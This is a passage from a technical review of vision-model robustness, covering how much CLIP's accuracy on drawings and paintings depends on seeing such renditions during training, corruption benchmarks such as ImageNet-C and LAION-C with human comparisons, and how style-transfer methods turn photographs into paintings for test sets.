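Unlike LAION-Natural, the random sample contains both renditions and the many images that the classifiers could not assign, some of which combine photographed and drawn elements. The models with swapped-in renditions avoid this confound because their data contains only images that the classifiers were confident about. Swapping in 13 million renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

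LAION-Natural might also lack some of the objects in the tests, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects each dataset shows. But their natural test sets cover largely the same ImageNet and DomainNet categories as the rendition sets, and the LAION-Natural model did slightly better on the natural sets than the random-sample model did. It could evidently recognise most of the objects in natural images but failed on drawings and paintings of them.

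Sorting errors probably make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. On a separate test set, only 95% of the images the classifier labelled natural were natural, so some renditions must have slipped into LAION-Natural. These would have helped the model, so accuracy might have been below 17.8% with a perfectly clean training set.

Still, 17.8% is far above chance, which is below 1% on these test sets. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on natural images transfers some of what it learns to drawings and paintings, but much less than you would expect from CLIP's usual scores.

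The result holds only for renditions. On harder sets of natural images, such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the LAION-Natural model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was much lower and closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs must therefore come from something else in the data, perhaps the variety of its photographs.

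### How many renditions are enough?

The random sample did nearly as well on renditions as the mixture with 13 million of them, though it probably contained only about half as many. Some of its ambiguous images may have helped, but this still suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first few million renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this more systematically by adding increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests, so natural images also helped models recognize renditions. Per image, however, renditions helped much more. This implies that in a web-scale corpus with billions of photographs, even a small share of sketches may be enough to make a sketch test easy.

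The team also varied the proportions while keeping the total size fixed, but their published paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. They recommend one to three natural images per rendition in the main text, but one to three renditions per natural image in a figure caption. The accuracies in the table above fit either recommendation, because the mixture with 16 million renditions did better overall than the one with 13 million but still has 2.6 natural images per rendition. Only an equal mixture falls within both ranges, and the team could not have tested one larger than 32 million images because they had only 16 million renditions.

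### Can one style of rendition teach another?

LAION-Natural excludes every kind of rendition, whereas a model in use may never have seen a particular style but will have seen many related ones. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this case on a smaller scale. They started with a base set of mostly natural images, added chosen domains from DomainNet, and trained CLIP on each combination. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of test classes.

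| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clipart, infographics, paintings and quick drawings | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in related styles, but no sketches, closed 10.6 of the 24.8 points between the worst and best results. The model did transfer to a style it hadn't seen, but it still did much worse than one trained on sketches of the test classes.

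Surprisingly, adding sketches of other DomainNet classes made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats or chairs, a model can learn that any sketch is probably a cat or a chair, and then mislabel a sketch of a dog as one of these. To test this, they replaced the added sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, as expected if the shortcut had been the problem.

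This experiment may also explain the 2023 result. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the images most similar to the test sketches, they left many other sketches and a wide mix of other styles. In Kempf's experiments, CLIP models that had seen no sketches of the test classes did best under these conditions. CLIP may therefore have kept most of its accuracy by combining objects it had learned from photographs with a style it had learned from drawings. Kempf and colleagues propose this as a likely explanation, but note that other factors could also have contributed.

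Transfer failed almost completely for quick drawings, the crude line doodles in DomainNet. A model classified 50.7% of them correctly when its training data included doodles of the same class, but only 1.7% when it did not. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the domain and might have encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate category. But when they retrained with neutral captions, accuracy on classes without doodles in the training data was only 0.7%.

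They then identified the neurons in the image encoder that contributed most to the correct answer for each class and domain, and compared these across domains. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other domains than those domains shared with each other. The team concludes that a model can transfer knowledge between two styles only if it processes them in similar ways, starting in its intermediate layers. The comparison is correlational, but it is consistent with a model having memorised doodles class by class.

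Kempf and colleagues also give some reason to think that captions matter. When they trained ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures of domains, robustness rose with diversity, as it had for CLIP, but stayed consistently below CLIP's. They suggest that rich captions could explain the difference. Fang's team had found no benefit from captions, though their models were far less accurate on sketches.

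### Do the results hold for larger models?

The comparison of training with and without renditions used at most 57 million images and a small architecture, while *Perception Encoder* trained on 5.4 billion images, about 95 times as many. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their result should hold at larger scale. They repeated the comparison with training sets from 4 million images upwards, and the ratio for most rendition sets stayed around 0.4. They also cite evidence from Fang and colleagues that effective robustness depends on the training distribution and is little affected by size or loss.

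These arguments lead to different predictions for strong models. In the 57-million-image comparison, the odds of a correct answer on renditions were 0.66 to 1 with the random sample and 0.22 to 1 with LAION-Natural, a factor of three apart. If the difference in effective robustness stays fixed on the logit scale, the odds will keep differing by that factor. A future model that gets 90% of renditions right after ordinary web training would have odds of 9 to 1, so a counterpart trained without renditions would have odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. If the ratio of accuracies stayed at 0.45 instead, the counterpart would get about 40%.

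Both predictions imply that contamination still matters at scale, but a loss of 15 points is very different from a loss of 50. The two rules give similar results at the low accuracies in these experiments, so we cannot tell from the published ratios which is closer to the truth. Finding out would require training a much more accurate model on natural images alone. Kempf and colleagues, who used training sets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, suggest LAION-Natural as a base for larger experiments but lacked the computing resources to run them.

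Work on fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence from pretrained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that its performance degraded on datasets further from ImageNet. This is consistent with domain contamination, because fine-tuning on photographs could erase what CLIP had learned from other kinds of image. But it does not show how CLIP would have done if it had never seen those other kinds.

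*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tested methods that fine-tune a pretrained model on some domains for use on others. They succeeded mainly on images that the pretrained model already matched well to their class names, and this match predicted success better than similarity to the training images. The study proposes calling the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining". The evidence doesn't fully support that name because, as with *OODBench*, a poorly matched image may be hard for the model without being new to it.

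These retraining experiments used only contrastive models and ordinary classifiers. Generative VLMs often build on a contrastive image encoder and may inherit its weaknesses, but they also train on additional images, and their language model could help them interpret a drawing from context. Repeating the experiment for such a model would require removing renditions from every stage of its training.

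Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose renditions because people interpret abstract drawings easily, whereas machines often depend on texture. They expect similar results for other domains, but a classifier may be harder to build for some of them. Li and colleagues raise the same question about corruptions, since a model that performs well on blurry or noisy images may have trained on many such images from the web.

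## Do image corruptions still test web-trained models?

ImageNet-C became the standard test of robustness to corruption when most classifiers were trained on curated photographs. LAION-C is designed to be as unfamiliar to web-trained models as ImageNet-C was to those classifiers. It uses artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of bent vertical lines.

### The ImageNet-C recipe

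Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions that cameras, weather and software commonly produce, and sorted them into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks, as from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic warping of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

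Applying 15 corruptions at five severities each gives 75 versions of every validation photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image, so no two photographs get the same fog pattern.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

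$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error rates on increasingly severe fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The sums are 265 and 395, so the corruption error, which is their ratio, is 67%. But the model may be better at recognising objects in any photograph, so the relative corruption error subtracts each model's error on clean images from every term. If the clean errors are 24% and 44%, the sums fall to 145 and 175, and the relative corruption error is 83%, which cuts the model's apparent advantage over AlexNet by about half.

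In 2019, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets. The ResNets were better classifiers, but they lost about as much accuracy to corruption as AlexNet. Some newer architectures improved robustness considerably.

The benchmark's rules prohibited training on its 15 corruptions but allowed other distortions and routine operations such as cropping and mirroring. In earlier experiments, a network trained on one kind of blur did not handle other kinds well, so training on the 15 corruptions could raise a model's score without making it any better at handling others.

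### When the corruptions became familiar

The rule began to weaken even before web-scale training. Li and colleagues note that some ways of altering training images raised ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled the benchmark's corruptions. Other researchers responded with new test sets. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes several, including ImageNet-C̄, which uses ten corruptions that look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene geometry to make blur and fog more realistic.

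Training on a web-scale corpus breaks the rule unintentionally. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar images for all four groups. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how much training on them helps. They did not count the images or retrain a model without them, so the evidence is weaker than it is for sketches and paintings.

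Familiar corruptions can still be difficult for web-trained models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an unmodified CLIP model averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ranging from 55.0% under brightness changes down to 13.0% under Gaussian noise. The models that Li and colleagues tested averaged close to 60% or more at every severity, but most had been fine-tuned on ImageNet after their web training. The claim that ImageNet-C is saturated therefore holds for strong, fine-tuned models but not for CLIP in general.

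Noise is hard partly because it destroys information. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of ways to steer a model's image representations, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Another reason is that CLIP's embeddings bunch together as severity rises, both within and between classes, as shown in work cited by *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Small errors then matter more in zero-shot classification, which depends on the distances between embeddings.

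Wang and colleagues add that corruption robustness does not necessarily increase with the size of the model or its training set, and that large models gain little robustness for the extra computation they require. ImageNet-C can still show which models perform badly on poor-quality images, but it cannot show whether a model that performs well would also handle a distortion absent from its training data.

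### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues presented LAION-C at ICML 2025. They looked for distortions that are rare even on the web and that interfere with specific visual cues. The table gives the settings at the weakest and strongest of the five intensities.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest to strongest | Cue it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide | Edges and textures, with misleading objects in the tiles |
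| Glitch | Random regions slide sideways and colour channels separate | 4 regions by 8% of the width to 20 regions by 200% | Overall arrangement and texture |
| Vertical lines | Short bent lines in the local average colour replace everything | 224 to 60 columns | Contours and texture |
| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover it | 150 to 1,000 shapes | Visible parts of the object, and colour |
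| Stickers | Small patches from other photographs cover it | 100 to 1,200 patches | Visible parts of the object, with misleading details |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares of a 14-by-14 grid become lighter or darker | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels | Consistent lighting |

The paper describes the mosaic's settings, 4 to 28, as tiles per side in the text but as tile sizes in the table's caption. Only the second reading makes sense, because more tiles would preserve more of the picture, making the highest intensity the easiest.

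Covering an object with geometric shapes tests amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as a whole. People have this ability from infancy. Stickers also require it, but each patch may contain a misleading feature from another object, such as a bit of fur or a wheel. Li and colleagues estimate that both distortions hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest.

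The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Because people cannot reliably choose among 1,000 classes, the team merged ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses, including dog, boat, fruit and tool, and removed photographs that showed objects from more than one. With 273 photographs per superclass, six distortions and five intensities, LAION-C contains

$$16 \times 273 \times 6 \times 5 = 131{,}040 \text{ images}.$$

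The team set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or the reference model, a medium-sized vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), could only guess. This leaves room for better models, but some of the hardest images may therefore contain nothing a person could recognise.

### How the models scored

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. Most of the 58 were image encoders with an ordinary classification layer on top, including several first trained as part of a CLIP model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would get about 6%.

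| Model | All | Mosaic | Glitch | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA-02 large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| CLIP ViT-H, trained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
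| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |

The two EVA models did best, especially on images with covered objects. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, covering objects with shapes or stickers gives these models a task close to their training, though the pictures themselves may be unfamiliar.

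Training on web-scale data did not guarantee a good score. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1%, while a CLIP model in the same size class trained on LAION averaged 36.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the CLIP model divides images into coarser patches, but the gap is what one would expect if LAION contained few pictures like these.

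Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C separates models better than older benchmarks. Across nine models trained on LAION-2B, they report a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 points for other OOD sets. The 27-point figure is hard to reconcile with the published scores, which include four models trained on LAION-2B. Their averages range from 36.4% to 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The reported figure probably also includes differences between distortions or intensities, which don't measure how well the benchmark separates models.

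ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models similarly but not identically. For 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66 between the two rankings. This measure is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so if there are no ties, 0.66 means that the benchmarks agree on 83% of pairs.

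The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini are less comparable with the rest. Both received a list of the 16 categories with examples and had to answer in one word, whereas the classifiers produced a probability for every ImageNet class, which the team averaged within each superclass. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, traces conflicting results about generative models to such differences in protocol. For example, discarding answers that are not on the list lowers these models' scores, and offering implausible alternatives raises them. The three-point gap between GPT-4o and the larger CLIP model therefore means little, but protocol is less likely to explain the 34-point gap between GPT-4o and ResNet-50.

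The two generative models also date from 2024, and LAION-C scores for their successors are hard to find. *Back to Source* (2026) reuses the six distortions, but uses them to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use.

### Do the distorted images contain enough information?

A model could fail on LAION-C because the distortions erase everything that identifies the object. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the larger CLIP model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, then tested it on LAION-C again.

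| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The gains were largest where the distortion was strong. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Mosaics at the highest intensity remained hard, though accuracy rose from 14.7% to 47.7%. The appendix's breakdowns for shapes and stickers, which average about 12% and 45% before fine-tuning, do not match the table above, so the results for these two distortions deserve less trust than those for the other four.

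The test shows that the images contain enough information to predict the label, but not that they still show a recognisable object. A patch of blue water between the stickers suggests a fish or a boat, and a network can learn such associations from 336,000 examples. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use. They present its accuracy as an upper bound that no normal model should be expected to reach.

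The experiment is also good evidence for the original complaint about ImageNet-C. Exposure to vertical lines raised accuracy on them by 42 points without any change to the architecture. If exposure to blurry web images has had even part of this effect, we can infer little from a CLIP model's score on blur about how it would handle a new distortion.

### The human experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students with normal or corrected vision and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each of the other 19 sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest and classified 600 images, for 11,400 trials in total. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Practice rounds used different photographs and distortions so that participants could not get used to the six test distortions in advance.

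The table compares the participants with the highest model score in the published results for each distortion, in percent.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitch | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

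People did best relative to the models on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and they beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. These distortions destroy local detail, but someone who ignores the detail may still make out the overall form. The best models did far better than people on the other three distortions. The gap was largest for geometric shapes, where the best model scored twice as high as the best participant.

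Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed the best networks on distorted images. Li and colleagues call the change a paradigm shift. The comparison somewhat favors the models. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best model is chosen from a much larger group. The image also disappeared after 2.5 seconds, and people might make out more of a hidden object if they had a minute to study it. Neither limitation is likely to explain the 40-point gap on geometric shapes, but correcting for either could reverse the half-point difference on glitches.

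### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Two observers with the same accuracy may be right about completely different images. Error consistency measures how often they are right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

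of the images, counting two correct answers or two wrong ones as agreement. If the observed share is $p_o$, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that both err on exactly the same images. Suppose a model gets 80% of images right and a person 60%. They would agree on 56% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is $0.14 / 0.44 \approx 0.32$. $\kappa$ doesn't depend on which wrong answer each one gave, so a person who takes a fish for a snake counts as agreeing with a model that takes it for a chair.

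Li and colleagues report values between 0 and 0.4 in their main text, but between 0.15 and 0.45 in the caption of the corresponding figure. Both ranges are similar to those in earlier work on older models. The team concludes that the best models have caught up with people by using different strategies, not by becoming more human-like. They suggest that some models may use the background. At high intensities, stickers cover almost the whole object, yet some models still name it correctly, perhaps from the bits of background that remain visible.

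These values are hard to interpret on their own because two observers who differ in accuracy cannot agree on every image, which keeps $\kappa$ below 1. In the example above, the model and the person can agree on at most 80% of images, which limits $\kappa$ to 0.55. A model that becomes much more accurate than people must therefore become less consistent with them on this measure, even if it recognizes objects in a similar way and only makes fewer mistakes.

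Varying intensity has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compared each model with all the human responses at once, mixing weak and strong distortions. If a person and a model each got 90% of the weakly distorted images right and 10% of the strongly distorted ones, with unrelated errors at each level, they would agree on 82% of images, against 50% expected by chance, and $\kappa$ would be 0.64. The extra agreement would arise only because strong distortions are harder for both. Some of the consistency in the real data may have the same cause, in which case people and models have even less in common than the published values suggest.

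Every participant saw different photographs, so the experiment cannot show how consistent two people would be, a comparison that would help to calibrate the measure. The individual errors are more informative. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. With stickers, its errors typically came from what was on the stickers. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached an answer, but this is the mistake one would expect from a model that recognises the parts of an image but not the whole. Li and colleagues say they have not yet worked out which cues the models use.

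### Does it matter that the distortions are artificial?

When Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness, they averaged accuracy over corruptions according to how often each occurs in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right],$$

where $C$ is the distribution of real-world corruptions. LAION-C's distortions have almost no weight in this average, so a model could fail on all of them and still be about as robust as possible by this definition.

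Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, choose corruptions to suit the model's intended use. Their DeepBench system gives GPT-4o a description of the use, such as satellite imaging or factory inspection, and a list of available corruptions. GPT-4o picks those likely to occur, and DeepBench keeps the ones picked in most of ten attempts. Satellite images get artificial clouds, for example, and factory images get a distortion of the pixel grid. DeepBench then measures how often a corruption changes the model's answer, which requires no labels. CLIP was the most robust of three contrastive models overall, though SigLIP, a later model from Google, did relatively better in some domains.

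DeepBench's approach is more useful to someone who wants to deploy a model soon. But its operations include changes in brightness, contrast and rotation that are common on the web, which is the weakness LAION-C was designed to avoid. Li and colleagues accept that their corruptions are artificial because they want ones that are new to the models. They treat LAION-C as a stand-in for the unexpected inputs a model will meet in use, which nobody can list in advance.

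The reply is persuasive on novelty, since almost any distortion that occurs naturally will also occur in a large enough web crawl. But LAION-C is a good stand-in for other unfamiliar images only if a model's score on it predicts how the model handles them, and Li and colleagues did not test this. Their results give some reason for doubt. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 13.5 points better than the larger CLIP model on stickers but 23.6 points worse on glitches. If performance on one new distortion predicts so little about performance on another, an average over six may not predict much about a seventh.

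### Corruption tests of current generative models

More recent studies of generative models have returned to everyday corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 corruptions at three severities and seven on-off changes such as mirroring, giving 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level problems with images.

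Most mild corruptions had little effect. On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of them lowered a model's accuracy by at most one point. A few corruptions were very damaging, with upsampling (enlarging the image by resampling) and elastic warping lowering accuracy by up to 34 points at high severity. A mild frosted-glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

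Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect that the fragility comes from dividing images into patches. Darkening a photograph leaves the pattern within each patch intact, whereas warping or scrambling it creates patterns that the encoder has not learned to interpret. The LAION-C results fit this idea fairly well, since GPT-4o and Gemini did best by far on the luminance checkerboard and much worse on mosaics and vertical lines.

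This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of familiarity. Dark and heavily compressed photographs are common on the web, and elastically warped ones presumably are not. The 2019 results suggest that familiarity is not the only factor. Neither AlexNet nor ResNet-50 was trained on any of the corruptions, yet ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet much more for brightness (a corruption error of 57) than for elastic warping (85) or frosted glass (89).

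Some of the other findings may be artifacts of the test. Frosted-glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty, but it could also mean that their three settings do not increase the damage steadily. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues attribute both drops to the models' reliance on normal orientation and colour. But if a question asks whether the cup is above the plate or what colour the car is, these changes also alter the correct answer, so a model that describes the altered picture accurately is marked wrong.

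To see how much the images mattered, Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without them. Models lost 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where they could often guess from the text. They therefore divided the loss from each corruption by the loss from removing the image. On MMBench, the loss from severe upsampling was 65.6% of the loss from removing the image. The ratio is unreliable when removing the image causes little loss. One Qwen model appeared to benefit from corruption on MMMU-Pro, with a ratio of −6.8%, but this corresponds to an average gain of about half a point, or two to three questions.

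Model size did not predict robustness well. Gemma lost 12.9 points under severe shot noise, while the Qwen models lost 5.1. The InternVL models lost 13.0 points under severe pixelation, while the Qwen models lost 6.1. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

A model can also recognise an object without recognising how the image has been distorted. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can identify a distortion and its severity. In its published examples, all five models recognised rotation and strong Gaussian blur, but even the best model failed on jitter. The models often identified the right distortion but misjudged its severity.

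Training against corruption also still helps. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, added noise to some of the image vectors that enter the language model and blanked out others, then trained the model to recover the originals. The trained models kept more of their accuracy under ImageNet-C-style noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, at both moderate and severe levels. The method follows the 2019 rule against training on the test corruptions because it alters the model's internal vectors, not the photographs. However, the image encoder's earlier web training, which Parikh and colleagues did not change, may still have included those corruptions.

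## How are photographs turned into paintings for a test set?

A painting rendering is a photograph that an algorithm has redrawn as a painting. It allows a fair comparison with the original only if the same question still has the same answer. Several kinds of program make these renderings, and they differ in how much of the photograph they preserve, and so in how often the original answer stays correct.

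An invented example is a photograph of a kitchen table with three cups on it. Two are large and close to the camera. The third is small and white, half hidden by a jug, and stands in front of a white curtain. The question is "How many cups are on the table?" and the stored answer is "three".

### Optimisation-based style transfer

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced neural style transfer in 2015. Their method relies on an image classifier that has already learned from photographs. Each layer of the classifier has many channels, and each channel responds to some feature, such as an edge or a colour, at every position in the image. Let $F^l_{ik}(x)$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$ to an image $x$. The content loss compares the new picture $x$ with the photograph $p$ at one of the deeper layers:

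$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,k} \left(F^l_{ik}(x) - F^l_{ik}(p)\right)^2.$$

Because the comparison goes position by position, it keeps the cups on the table and the curtain behind them. The style loss compares the new picture with a painting $a$ and ignores position. It uses the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds together, summed over the whole image:

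$$G^l_{ij}(x) = \sum_k F^l_{ik}(x)\,F^l_{jk}(x), \qquad L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2} \sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}(x) - G^l_{ij}(a)\right)^2.$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of channels in the layer, $M_l$ the number of positions, and $w_l$ the weight of the layer. The program starts from noise or the photograph and adjusts the pixels over hundreds of steps to reduce $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the result look more like a painting.

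Suppose one channel responds to thick strokes and another to blue, and their values at four positions are (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The Gram matrix then holds 5 for strokes with strokes, 2 for blue with blue, and 3 for strokes with blue. If we shuffle the four positions, all three numbers stay the same. The matrix records that thick strokes tend to be blue, but not where they are.

Only the content loss therefore helps keep the third cup in the picture, and its effect is weak. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide and the layer has 28 by 28 positions, a cup 20 pixels wide covers about six of the 784 positions. The program can lose the cup with only a small increase in content loss if that brings the picture closer to the style of the painting.

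### Adaptive instance normalisation

Optimising every picture separately takes too long for a large test set. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie published in 2017, needs only one pass through a network. An encoder computes the channel responses for the photograph and the painting. In each channel, the method then gives the photograph's responses $x$ the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's responses $y$:

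$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

A decoder turns the result back into an image. AdaIN matches fewer statistics than matching the full Gram matrix would. A channel's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix, divided by the number of positions, equals $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so AdaIN matches the diagonal but leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which measure how pairs of channels respond together.

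The rescaling can also hide an object. Suppose a channel has the value 2 at two background positions and 6 at two positions on the cup, which gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the painting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in that channel, the new values are 9, 9, 11 and 11. The gap between cup and background shrinks from 4 to 2. If this happens in many channels, the decoder may draw the white cup and the white curtain as one pale patch.

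### Diffusion image-to-image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, guided by a text prompt. To make a painting from a photograph $x_0$, the program first adds random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ leaves less of the photograph and adds more noise. The model then removes the noise, guided by a prompt such as "an oil painting of a kitchen table", and replaces what the noise covered with details that fit the prompt.

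A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the program adds. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the program adds the noise of step 30 and then removes it in 30 steps. The result still looks like a photograph at low strength and looks like a painting at high strength, though the painting may show a different table.

No setting gives full control over style and content separately. Noise hides fine detail before large shapes, and both brushwork and small cups are fine detail. A strength high enough for the model to paint convincing strokes may also hide the third cup.

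### Instruction-based editors

The newest programs take a photograph and a typed instruction, such as "Turn this into an oil painting and keep every object". *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used two of them, FLUX.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, to build difficult questions for VLMs. The edits replaced or altered objects but did not change the style. When an edit involved a small object in a busy scene, the programs often failed to make the requested change, left traces of the old object or changed something unrelated. A program that repaints the whole picture can make the same mistakes anywhere in it.

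A less direct method is to have a VLM describe the photograph and an image generator make a painting from the description. The generator never receives the photograph, so the result is a new picture of a similar scene. The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What reaches the painting | How the third cup can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Channel responses at each position | Losing it barely raises the content loss |
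| AdaIN | Rescaled channel responses | It blends into the curtain |
| Diffusion image-to-image | A noisy copy of the photograph | Noise covers it |
| Instruction-based editor | Whatever the editor keeps | The editor omits or redraws it |
| Redrawing from a description | Text only | The description leaves it out |

### One question through a pipeline

In *VOLDOGER*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2024) used this last method to redraw photographs as cartoons, pencil drawings and oil paintings. GPT-4o describes the photograph and adds the style to the description, and DALL-E 3 generates a picture from it. GPT-4o then compares the picture with the photograph. If the essential content differs, DALL-E 3 generates another, and after ten failures the pipeline drops the item.

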